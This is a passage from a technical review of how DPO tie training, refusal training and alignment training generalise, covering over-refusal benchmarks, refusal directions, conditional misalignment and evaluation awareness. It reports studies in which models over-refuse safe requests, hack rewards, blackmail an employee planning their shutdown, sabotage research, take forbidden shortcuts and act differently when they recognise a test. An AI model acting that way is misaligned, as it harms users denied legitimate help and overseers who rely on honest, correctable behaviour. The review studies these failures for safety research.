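Suppose ties make up 30% of the training data in the worked example. Among all pairs with equal accuracy, the longer answer now wins 64% of the time instead of 80%, and the final length weight falls from $1.39/\beta$ to about $0.60/\beta$. The accuracy weight can still grow.

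Moya and colleagues tested ties on a small Llama model that had to choose between descriptions of two hotels. Price, distance, rating and some amenities determined which hotel was better. In the training data, the better hotel almost always had the more attractive irrelevant details, such as the age of the building and the size of the lobby. In "informative" ties, the two hotels were roughly equal, but one had the most attractive irrelevant details and the other had the least attractive. In the other version, the slightly better hotel also had the more attractive details.

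| Link between irrelevant details and quality | DPO without ties | Other ties | Informative ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92.3% | 91.2% | 92.4% |
| None | 74.0% | 81.9% | 82.9% |
| Reversed | 64.2% | 76.9% | 86.7% |

Informative ties improved accuracy considerably without lowering it on familiar data. Oddly, the model then did better with a reversed link than with no link, which a simple loss of reliance would not explain. In a separate test with five seeds, accuracy under the reversed link rose from 64.1% to 75.5% when ties made up 10% of the data (about 560 ties), and to 86.4% when they made up half.

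### How many ties does a model need?

A tie that the model already scores equally has no effect on training, so some ties are more useful than others. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing ties. The more elaborate method uses gradients to estimate how much each tie would reduce reliance on the spurious trait. The simpler one trains a model without ties, measures the difference $m$ in its scores for the two answers in each tie, and keeps the ties with the largest differences.

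They prove that the simple method is the best choice on average among methods that use only these differences. The proof assumes a log-linear model, normally distributed spurious differences and a small total weight on the ties. In practice, the simple method did about as well as the elaborate one on a new version of the hotel task, and better on a second task with emojis.

The emoji task used real pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer, in which the safe answer always won. The researchers inserted small blue diamonds so that the safe answer had more of them in about 97.5% of training pairs. To make a tie, they paired a safe answer with a copy that had no diamonds. In the hotel task, they made ties by copying the irrelevant details from another hotel. They trained each model on 5,000 ordinary comparisons plus the ties.

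| | No ties | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, link reversed | 30.5% | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Hotels, no link | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Hotels, average $m^2$ on new ties | 27.4 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Emojis, no link | 71.1% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Emojis, average $m^2$ on new ties | 20.7 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The rows for $m^2$ come close to measuring a reliance shift. The two answers in a tie differ only in the spurious trait, and the DPO score subtracts the starting model's preference, so $m$ measures how much training changed the model's response to that trait. Without ties, a typical difference for hotels was about $\sqrt{27.4} \approx 5.2$, which in the Bradley–Terry model means choosing one of two equally good hotels 99.5% of the time. With all the ties, the difference was about 0.7, which means choosing one of them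 67% of the time.

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones when the link was reversed, and on emojis, 500 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The best number of selected ties probably depends on the task and the model. With Qwen3-4B, a larger model, 500 selected ties raised accuracy on reversed hotel pairs to only 62.6%, compared with 27.2% for random ties, though this test used a single seed.

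These figures come from models trained on ordinary comparisons and ties together from the start. When the researchers instead used all the ties to further train a model that had already finished preference training, accuracy on hotels with no link rose to 86.9%, but the average $m^2$ also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8. Higher accuracy therefore did not prove lower reliance. The increase in $m^2$ is not conclusive either, because $m$ also grows if further training enlarges all of the model's score differences.

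Tie training requires someone to at least suspect which trait is spurious and to judge when two answers are equally good. A commenter on the researchers' post about the method, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, raised the case where people can't measure real quality and can only check whether an answer looks good after careful inspection. A respondent agreed that ties could then reduce the model's reliance on what looks good at a glance, but could not take it beyond the careful judgement. Ties for one trait might also make the model rely more on a correlated trait, as the length penalty seems to have done. Neither study reports a test for this.

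### Safety comparisons

Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks or from data about general helpfulness. Bharadwaj and colleagues used everyday questions, invented opinions and questions about language research, and Lamparth and colleagues used general instructions. The emoji task comes closest to safety training because its answers and safety judgements are real. It shows that a model trained with DPO on safety comparisons can learn to rely on an irrelevant trait. Ties reduced this reliance but didn't remove it. With all 2,000 ties, accuracy was 92.6% on pairs like those in training and 75.5% when the link between diamonds and safety was reversed. Without ties, accuracy on pairs like those in training was 96.1%.

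However, the researchers planted the diamonds and made them an almost perfect sign of the safe answer. The link between natural traits and safety is likely to be weaker and harder to isolate. It may also run in the opposite direction from the one in helpfulness data. For example, if the safe answers in a dataset are mostly short refusals and the unsafe ones are detailed instructions, the average length difference is negative, and the first DPO update will favour short answers. The arithmetic of the first update applies to safety data too, but the biases there may differ in size and direction from those measured in reward models.

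Developers could measure these links in existing safety data before training on it. They could also build a test from natural comparisons in which the usual link does not hold. *BiasReducer* (2026) did this for general questions by collecting 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. For a safety dataset dominated by short refusals, the equivalent would be pairs in which the safe answer is the longer one.

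## Refusal training and the wording of requests

Refusal training can have a side effect similar to that of unlearning, which can make models fail on harmless questions that contain a word from the forget set. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones, but a chatbot may learn to base its refusals partly on alarming words. It then turns down some safe requests, a fault known as over-refusal or exaggerated safety. There is good evidence that single words affect refusals in recent models. Few studies compare the same model before and after safety training, so it is less clear how much of this effect the training caused.

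### How a word can become a cue for refusal

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the training loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_i \ell(y_r^i \mid x_h^i; \theta) + (1-\alpha) \sum_j \ell(y_a^j \mid x_b^j; \theta).$$

The first sum pairs harmful requests $x_h$ with refusals $y_r$, and the second pairs harmless requests $x_b$ with helpful answers $y_a$. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. As in unlearning, the loss does not indicate which part of a request makes it harmful.

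Suppose "kill" occurs in 100 of 10,000 harmful training requests and in one of 10,000 harmless ones. A model that refused every request containing the word would be right on 100 of those 101 requests. It would correctly refuse to explain how to kill a person, but it would also refuse to explain how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Because the data contains so few harmless uses of "kill", training does little to teach the model to consider the verb's object. A model that relies on words like this can also miss harmful requests that don't contain them.

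Ordinary phrases can also become cues for refusal. Xue and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help creating a fake testimonial video. Training pairs the whole request, including harmless phrases like "Can you help me" and "create a video", with a refusal. The researchers call these phrases refusal triggers.

### Matched safe and unsafe requests

The first systematic test of over-refusal was *XSTest* (2023), by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues. They wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, then made small edits to produce 200 unsafe counterparts. The questions about killing a process and killing a person are one such pair. Other safe questions involve figures of speech, video games, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. The researchers read all the models' answers themselves and counted an answer as a partial refusal if it mixed refusing with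 helping.

The table shows their results for three models of the time. A system prompt is a set of instructions the model receives before the user's request.

| Model | Safe: full refusal | Safe: partial | Unsafe: full refusal | Unsafe: partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
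| Mistral-7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% | 2% |

Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that put an alarming phrase in a safe context, such as a video game. It usually acknowledged the context and refused anyway. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models were overly sensitive to certain words, probably because words like "killing" had mostly occurred in unsafe requests during safety training. They couldn't check this explanation because the training data were not public.

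The two Llama 2 rows come from the same trained model, so its system prompt accounts for much of the over-refusal. The differences between Llama 2, Mistral-7B and GPT-4 are weak evidence about safety training, because these models differ in many other ways. GPT-4 refused none of the questions with double meanings or figures of speech, but it fully refused 52% of those about fictional characters' private details, which suggests that some refusals are reactions to a whole topic rather than to one word.

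Newer models soon answered nearly all the safe XSTest questions. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) therefore built a larger test, *OR-Bench*, automatically. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests and rewrote each one into five harmless ones. Three other models then voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 requests, and the researchers estimate that about 1.8% of them are harmful. They also selected about 1,000 hard requests that at least three leading models had refused. Harmful requests are probably more common in this subset, since models are more likely to refuse them.

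Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also refused more of the hard safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The correlation would be much the same if all the models used the same imperfect signs of danger but some had a lower threshold for refusing, so it doesn't show that the more cautious models rely on different features.

### Current models

Over-refusal in recent models varies greatly with the subject. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested biology questions and found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused questions classed as benign 91.7% of the time and borderline ones every time. The benign figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 12 questions, each asked five times. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro each refused less than 1% of all the questions, including the borderline ones. Their refusal rates rose to as much as 36%, 31% and 87%, respectively,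 when the questions were framed differently, so a model's refusal rate on one version of a test can be misleading.

Anthropic reported in the system card for its model Claude Opus 5 (2026) that the model rarely gave harmful responses to harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The company's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, in cybersecurity tests, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

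Some refusals come from systems outside the model. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, separate classifiers, which screen requests for misuse, will continue to block some benign ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, distinguishes refusals by a provider's system from refusals by the model. Without this distinction, a tester could mistake the effect of a classifier for an effect of safety training.

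### Changing a single word

XSTest keeps the alarming word and changes the rest of the request. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, instead took safe OR-Bench requests that a model had refused and replaced one influential word with a less alarming synonym. A separate model checked that the meaning stayed the same. Across eight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families, these replacements lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points. Replacing a word with little influence changed the rate by at most 2 points.

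Changing the wording while keeping the request the same comes close to measuring feature reliance directly. The second kind of replacement is an important control because models answer somewhat differently each time. Requests chosen because a model refused them would probably be refused less often on a second try, even unedited. The researchers chose the words they expected to matter most, so a typical word would have a smaller effect.

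In another test, the researchers added an unrelated word to 20 safe requests that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. The ten words expected to have the strongest effect, mostly sexual terms and slurs, raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points compared with neutral words. This result is harder to interpret because in nearly all the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have been responding to a request whose meaning had changed.

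The words that matter also differ between models. When the researchers ranked words by their expected effect, the correlations between Qwen3.5-4B's ranking and those of the other models ranged from 0.36 to 0.76. A list of alarming words that works well for testing one model may therefore miss many of the words that affect another.

All eight models had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The experiment shows that they rely on individual words, but it can't show whether safety training increased that reliance because it didn't include an earlier version of each model.

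### The same model before and after refusal training

Xue and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 that other developers had modified to refuse very little, using harmful requests paired with refusals. For the harmless part of the training data, they compared about 22,000 general instructions with 248 requests made by removing the harmful intent from the harmful ones. For instance, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it legally.

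The table shows how often the Llama model refused. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

| Test requests | Before training | General harmless data | Matched harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (SorryBench) | 14.3% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| Harmful (JailbreakBench) | 20% | 100% | 97% |
| Safe (JailbreakBench) | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Safe (hard OR-Bench requests) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
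| Safe (Koala, general requests) | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Maths problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |

Refusal training caused over-refusal here, but alarming words cannot explain all of it, since the model also refused school maths problems, which contain hardly any. With general harmless data, the model refused almost everything in several tests. Developers of commercial chatbots use far more varied data, so these rates are not estimates for their models.

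The matched data greatly reduced over-refusal but led to a few more answers to harmful requests. The results for Qwen2.5 were similar, with refusals on the hard OR-Bench requests falling from 99.6% to 51.6%. In Xue and colleagues' figures, over-refusal was still higher than before training in nine of ten comparisons and equal in the other, although they write that their method brought it below the baseline.

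They also tested whether the model refused safe requests more often when they were more like the harmful training texts. They took the requests with the harmful intent removed and rewrote them in three steps, making them less similar to those texts each time. Training with $\alpha = 0.2$ and general harmless data raised the Llama 3 model's refusal rate from 3.6% to 71.4% on the unrewritten requests and from 2.0% to 45.4% on the least similar ones.

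This difference suggests that the model had learned something about the content or wording of the training requests beyond a general tendency to refuse. But the rewriting also made the requests shorter and vaguer, and removed some of the objects and actions they mentioned. The experiment cannot show which of these changes mattered.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

A model could refuse a safe request because it classifies the request as harmful, or because something else triggers a refusal. To distinguish these cases, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares activations at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt. The prompt ends with fixed text, called the chat template, that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's answer begins.

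The researchers found the typical activations for harmful requests that models refused and for harmless requests that models answered, then checked which group the models' mistakes resembled. At the end of the request, wrongly refused harmless requests were closer to the harmless group. At the end of the chat template that follows the request, they were closer to the refused group. Harmful requests that models had answered showed the reverse pattern. The models' activations thus contained information that a request was harmless even when the models refused it, which is another case of a model not using information it has.

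Activations can also separate two groups of requests for a reason unrelated to harmfulness. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured harmfulness in a similar way, at the end of the instruction, in 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of them, the last token explained the readings. The activations for wrongly refused requests might therefore resemble those for other harmless requests partly because the requests end in the same way.

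Zhao and colleagues went further by changing the activations. They computed a harmfulness direction, the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, and a refusal direction, which separates refused from accepted requests. In their conference slides, they report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2, where 1 means they are identical. Adding either direction to a harmless request could make the models refuse.

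The researchers then asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as an answer. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

It is less certain that the refusal direction left the model's assessment of harm unchanged. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request, but it is also a typical way to begin a refusal. In the comments on the researchers' post about the study, a reader asked whether the direction produces real refusals or just words associated with them. The researchers replied that it may just produce the words.

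The study covered only models already trained to follow instructions, so it does not show that safety training separated harmfulness from refusal. An exploratory post by Maruyama and Pace, *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, follows one open model, Olmo 3 7B, through its training. The harmfulness directions changed markedly when fine-tuning began, but fine-tuning also taught the model to follow instructions in general, so the safety examples may not have caused the change.

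The post also illustrates how easily vocabulary can distort a probe's results. Near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing, a probe already separated harmful from harmless requests with a score above 0.9 (chance is 0.5). When the researchers reworded the test requests, the score fell to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### The fixed text around a request

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied how models use the template text that follows a request. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length and tested six safety-trained models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They measured attention, the weights that determine how much information a model takes from each earlier position. With harmful requests, attention shifted from the request towards the template.

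Attention alone does not show that this information affects the decision. The researchers therefore replaced some of a model's activations for a harmful request with those for the paired harmless request, either in the request or in the template. A probe on the final activations measured how far the model had moved towards complying. Replacing activations in the template had a large effect, even when limited to a few attention heads, the units that carry information between positions. Replacing activations in the request had much less effect in most models.

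Leong and colleagues concluded that safety decisions rely too heavily on the template, but their experiment mainly shows where the model gathers information before it answers. The template's text is the same for every request, but the model computes the template's activations after reading the request, so they can carry information about whether it is harmful. That information could come from a sound judgement based on the request's full meaning or from a crude reaction to one word.

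Other studies found similar results. Zhang and colleagues could predict an alarming word's effect on refusal much more easily from the activations at the end of the template than from those at the word itself. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested a wider range of models, including DeepSeek and gpt-oss, and found strong signals of harmfulness in the template tokens that introduce the model's answer. None of this shows that safety training created the dependence on the template. Leong and colleagues studied only safety-trained models, and models might also form other kinds of decisions at the template tokens. Comparing each model with a version trained on the same template without refusals would help settle the question.

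### Adversarial training of language models

For language models, adversarial training usually means altering harmful requests so that the model is more likely to comply, then training it to refuse them anyway. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) reduces the computation this takes by perturbing the vectors that represent words instead of the words themselves. To check whether the models had also learned to refuse harmless requests, the researchers counted refusals on 5,700 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

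| Starting model | Before | Unlikelihood loss | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 20 | not reported |
| Zephyr-7B | 0 | 217 | not reported |

The unlikelihood loss directly lowers the probability of harmful answers. The preference loss, IPO, is related to DPO. Zephyr-7B trained with R2D2, an older method that trains against altered text, refused 308 of the questions, or 5.4%.

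Adversarial training can raise over-refusal, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the model and the loss function. Exam questions contain few alarming requests, so the increase could well be larger on a test like XSTest. The counts don't include models trained on the same refusals without perturbations, so it is unclear whether the perturbations or the refusal examples caused the increase.

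### Reducing over-refusal without new training data

Training on matched harmless data changes what a model learns, but developers can also intervene when it answers. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) noticed that when a model wrongly refuses, words that would begin a helpful answer are still among its likely next words. Their method compares the model's word probabilities with and without an extreme safety prompt to find the words the prompt makes more likely. It then raises or lowers the probability of those words depending on the request.

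Across five datasets, the method reduced refusals of safe requests by 10.35% on average and increased refusals of malicious ones by 0.13%. It barely affected safety on these tests, but it requires the model to compute an extra set of probabilities. It also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so any reliance on alarming words that training produced remains when the model is run without the method.

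Another approach is to tie refusal more closely to the model's internal representation of harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues used that representation to classify requests, and found it especially good at recognising safe requests that the model had wrongly refused. *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes a model to link the harmfulness and refusal directions, and reports better safety without a loss of general capabilities. The results from Olmo suggest that the harmfulness direction can itself partly reflect vocabulary. If it does, linking refusal to it could preserve some of the reliance on alarming words.

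## Alignment training that holds in some situations and not in others

A model's good behaviour can depend on the whole situation as well as on the wording of a request. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour for its Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. But developers also use such models as agents, which act through tools such as email accounts and file systems. A model that has learned to behave well in conversation may not do so as an agent.

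*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models in a simulated financial system with fixed rules. Some models that followed the rules when they could only write text broke them when they could carry out transactions. The comparison shows that the setting affects behaviour, but it doesn't show whether safety training made models more sensitive to the setting.

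### Why good behaviour in tests is ambiguous

Suppose a model does something harmful in 40% of tempting situations, both in conversation and when acting as an agent. A developer trains it on conversations until it always behaves well in them. The model may have learned a general disposition to avoid harm, or a rule that applies only in conversations. The invented numbers below illustrate both possibilities.

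| Harmful acts after training | General disposition | Rule tied to chats |
|---|---|---|
| In conversations | 0% | 0% |
| In agent tasks | 0% | 28% |
| On a test that is 95% conversations | 0% | 1.4% |
| In use, if half the work is agent tasks | 0% | 14% |

Both models have the same training loss, because the loss contains no term for agent tasks. This is another case of underspecification. Which model the developer gets depends on what was easier to learn and on how the model behaved before this training.

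### Safety training after reward hacking

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found such a split in a realistic training pipeline (*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*). The figures here come from a summary in *Conditional misalignment* by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026). The models had learned through reinforcement learning to hack rewards, exploiting flaws in how their tasks were graded. They also became misaligned in other ways that this training had not directly taught, which is called emergent misalignment.

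The researchers then gave the models standard RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment fell to zero on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained on some agent evaluations. The tests included realistic work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In the worst result, the rate of misalignment after safety training was 70% of the earlier rate, so a model that had misbehaved in 40% of cases would still do so in 28%.

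The comparison uses the same models before and after safety training, so it is good evidence that the training worked unevenly. It is weaker evidence about which feature of the situation mattered, because chat and agent evaluations differ in task, length and the harm a model can do, as well as in format.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is allowed. The idea is that a model that hacks with permission need not learn to break rules in general. The method reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic began using it in training Claude. It worked less well when the researchers added the permission to finished episodes and then trained a model to imitate them. Misalignment still appeared, especially on agent evaluations.

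The successful version included the permission both when the model produced its attempts and when it learned from them, but not in the evaluations. The results therefore don't show how the model would behave if a user's prompt happened to resemble the permission.

### The same question with and without a cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested this kind of resemblance. They used a dataset in which an assistant writes insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. Models fine-tuned on it alone also give harmful advice and express extreme views on subjects other than programming. The researchers mixed this code with ordinary helpful conversations, which earlier work had proposed as a remedy, and then asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They asked each question with and without a system prompt requiring the answer as a Python string.

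| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The percentages are the share of answers that were misaligned. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers, even in the Python format, so the comparison comes close to measuring a change in which features the model relies on. Cutting the share of insecure code in GPT-4o's fine-tuning data from 90% to 20% hardly reduced misalignment in the Python format. A developer who asked only the plain questions would have concluded that even a little ordinary data solved the problem.

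The cue can also be a topic. In another dataset, recipes contained a poisonous ingredient only if they also contained fish. After training on a mix in which these recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip and to none from a user bored on a road trip.

Training on good conversations after the insecure code reduced misalignment much more than mixing the two did. After 10,000 such examples, the misalignment rate in the Python format was 0.41%, about ten times the rate on plain questions. That is roughly three answers in 800, concentrated in two of the eight questions. This supports the claim that some conditional misalignment remains, but the effect is small.

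With inoculation prompting, the cues that bring back a suppressed behavior were less predictable. The researchers used a dataset that, in training, leads GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a prompt requires a particular answer format. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler's name as its own in 31% of answers in that format. They then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, this largely suppressed the persona when there was no system prompt, but repeating the instruction at test time brought it back in nearly 100% of answers. In some models, the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought it back, apparently because those models relied more on the instruction's wording than on its meaning. The effect varied greatly between random seeds, and with a different inoculation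 prompt, only very similar instructions brought the persona back.

Two changes that make the experiments more like Anthropic's training reduced the problem. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers from its own responses rather than another model's, misalignment fell from 21.6% to 11.6% under the exact inoculation prompt and disappeared under similar or opposite prompts. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment was 3.1% after training on another model's responses with their written reasoning, 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning, and 18.4% in an earlier version that had no reasoning. These differences may partly explain why inoculation worked better for MacDiarmid and colleagues. But Dubiński and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, so they did not test whether inoculation leaves similar cues after reinforcement learning.

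The researchers could choose good cues because they knew what the harmful training data looked like. A developer who doesn't know that some data is harmful would have to guess. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, but for context-dependent misalignment it argues only that the expected harm is low. Its listed limitations include the possibility that some forms of misalignment are harder to find than expected.

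### Training on cases like the test

Kutasov and colleagues tried to correct a failure that Anthropic had already found in Claude 4. They tested a model in three fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by unethical means. In one, the model reads emails revealing that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair, and it can blackmail the employee. In another it can sabotage research, and in the third it can frame someone for a crime.

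The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that did not take the unethical option. To improve the responses, they then generated them with added instructions about ethics and transparency, and removed those instructions before training. These responses more often explained why an action would be wrong. A third dataset contained only conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice. The table shows average misalignment on the three tests.

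| Training data | Misaligned |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning (about 30 million) | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning (about 85 million) | about 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million) | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting of the answers | 19% |

The advice data worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas and used about a twenty-eighth as many tokens, even though the model in these conversations only gave advice and never had to act. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a separate audit that covers a broader range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misalignment on that audit.

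The last row of the table shows how much the content of the answers mattered. In the final step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, training on the same kind of conversation barely improved on the original model, so exposure to varied ethical problems was not enough. Ethical reasoning alone did not ensure broad improvement either, since the larger set of dilemmas also contained it but did not help on the audit.

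Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, which resembled dilemmas from its training. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in many other ways.

### Constitution documents and stories

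Another approach changed what the model expected of AI systems before it learned to converse. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models, which had not yet had any chat training, on artificial documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary conversations. A large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. (These models had a different starting point and faced only the blackmail scenarios, so the figures are not comparable with the 22% above.)

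Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and they did not target blackmail or the other test dilemmas. Adding about 12,000 of them to the documents reduced misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know which property of the stories caused this. The stories were designed to show good mental health, such as setting boundaries and staying calm, but any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

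The benefit also lasted through reinforcement learning. Versions of a smaller Claude model trained on the constitution documents stayed ahead of versions trained without them. But the models trained on the documents still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, so whether a model applies what it has learned about its character may still depend partly on how a question is worded.

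Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the dilemma experiments, in which the obvious method failed to improve the audit results.

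Training against a test can also improve behaviour outside that test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that improved scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods also helped on a benchmark left out of the search, in separate audits with longer conversations, and on larger models. Optimising for several benchmarks may have made it harder to succeed by learning the format of one. The failures they studied, such as sycophancy, may also be easier to correct than others.

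### Cue, coverage or conflict

Good behaviour might not carry over from one situation to another for at least three reasons, each of which predicts a different pattern of results. Whether the model applies what it has learned may depend on a context cue, such as the chat format. Its safety training may have covered too few situations, so that elsewhere it behaves as it did before that training. Or other training may have rewarded the opposite behaviour.

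| Experiment | Context cue | Too little coverage | Conflicting training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the cue and keep the decision the same | Behaviour changes | Little change | Little change, unless the cue marks the conflicting tasks |
| Add safety examples that contain the cue but no new kind of decision | Large improvement | Little improvement | Depends on how many |
| Repeat training without the suspected conflicting tasks | Little change | Little change | Large improvement |

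These explanations can overlap. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the insecure code conflicted with the good conversations, and the Python format determined which behaviour appeared. MacDiarmid and colleagues' results fit all three explanations, because their models learned to hack rewards on some tasks and then received safety training only on chat-like prompts.

Kutasov and colleagues favour the explanation that Claude 4 misbehaved mainly because its alignment training covered too few situations. They suggest that a model in an unfamiliar dilemma treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts as AIs do in science fiction. The success of the stories supports this. But the model was much more likely to misbehave when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The AI's name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong, so this is evidence that the model's behaviour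 depended partly on a context cue, though misalignment was still fairly common when the AI was called Claude.

They also changed the chat training itself, keeping the users' harmful requests but adding longer, more varied system prompts and definitions of tools that were never needed. Behaviour in the test dilemmas then improved slightly faster, a small but significant difference. If the tool definitions were responsible, the model had probably tied its good behaviour partly to the absence of tools, since these examples taught it nothing about working as an agent. However, some of the new system prompts tried to justify the harmful request, which could have taught the model to resist bad arguments. Adding only the tool definitions would show whether they caused the improvement.

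The argument that conflicting training didn't cause the problem is less convincing. Kutasov and colleagues point out that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, even in the baseline model. But that run used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it couldn't show whether rewards for programming or other skills were the cause. The success of better safety data doesn't rule this out either, because good data can outweigh a conflict as well as fill a gap. A more informative experiment would be to train copies of one model on the same safety data, with and without the tasks that reward those skills, and compare how the copies behave as agents.

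### Recognising a test

Models may also respond to signs that they are being tested, which could distort all these evaluations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts, down from 34%, while the rate for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one environment, and the line may also have worked as a hint to behave well.

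Models sometimes recognise a test without saying so. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found cases of this in Claude Opus 4.6 by translating its activations into text. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that such recognition shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that this figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

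Developers can test whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test by suppressing its internal representation of being tested and measuring what it then does. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Lindsey's team used steering, which alters a model's activations, to reduce evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda (2025) noted in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better there than more complex methods. Steering leaves the task's text unchanged, unlike adding a line to the prompt. It still needs a control that alters the activations by the same amount in an unrelated direction, because any large disturbance could change behaviour.

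## Comparing a model's internal features before and after fine-tuning

Lindsey's team could steer Claude Sonnet 4.5 because they already knew which internal feature to look for. A developer who doesn't know what safety training changed can compare the model's activations before and after that training. Such comparisons can reveal changes that ordinary tests miss, but they also produce false leads. A change in activations may also have little effect on what the model writes.

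### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

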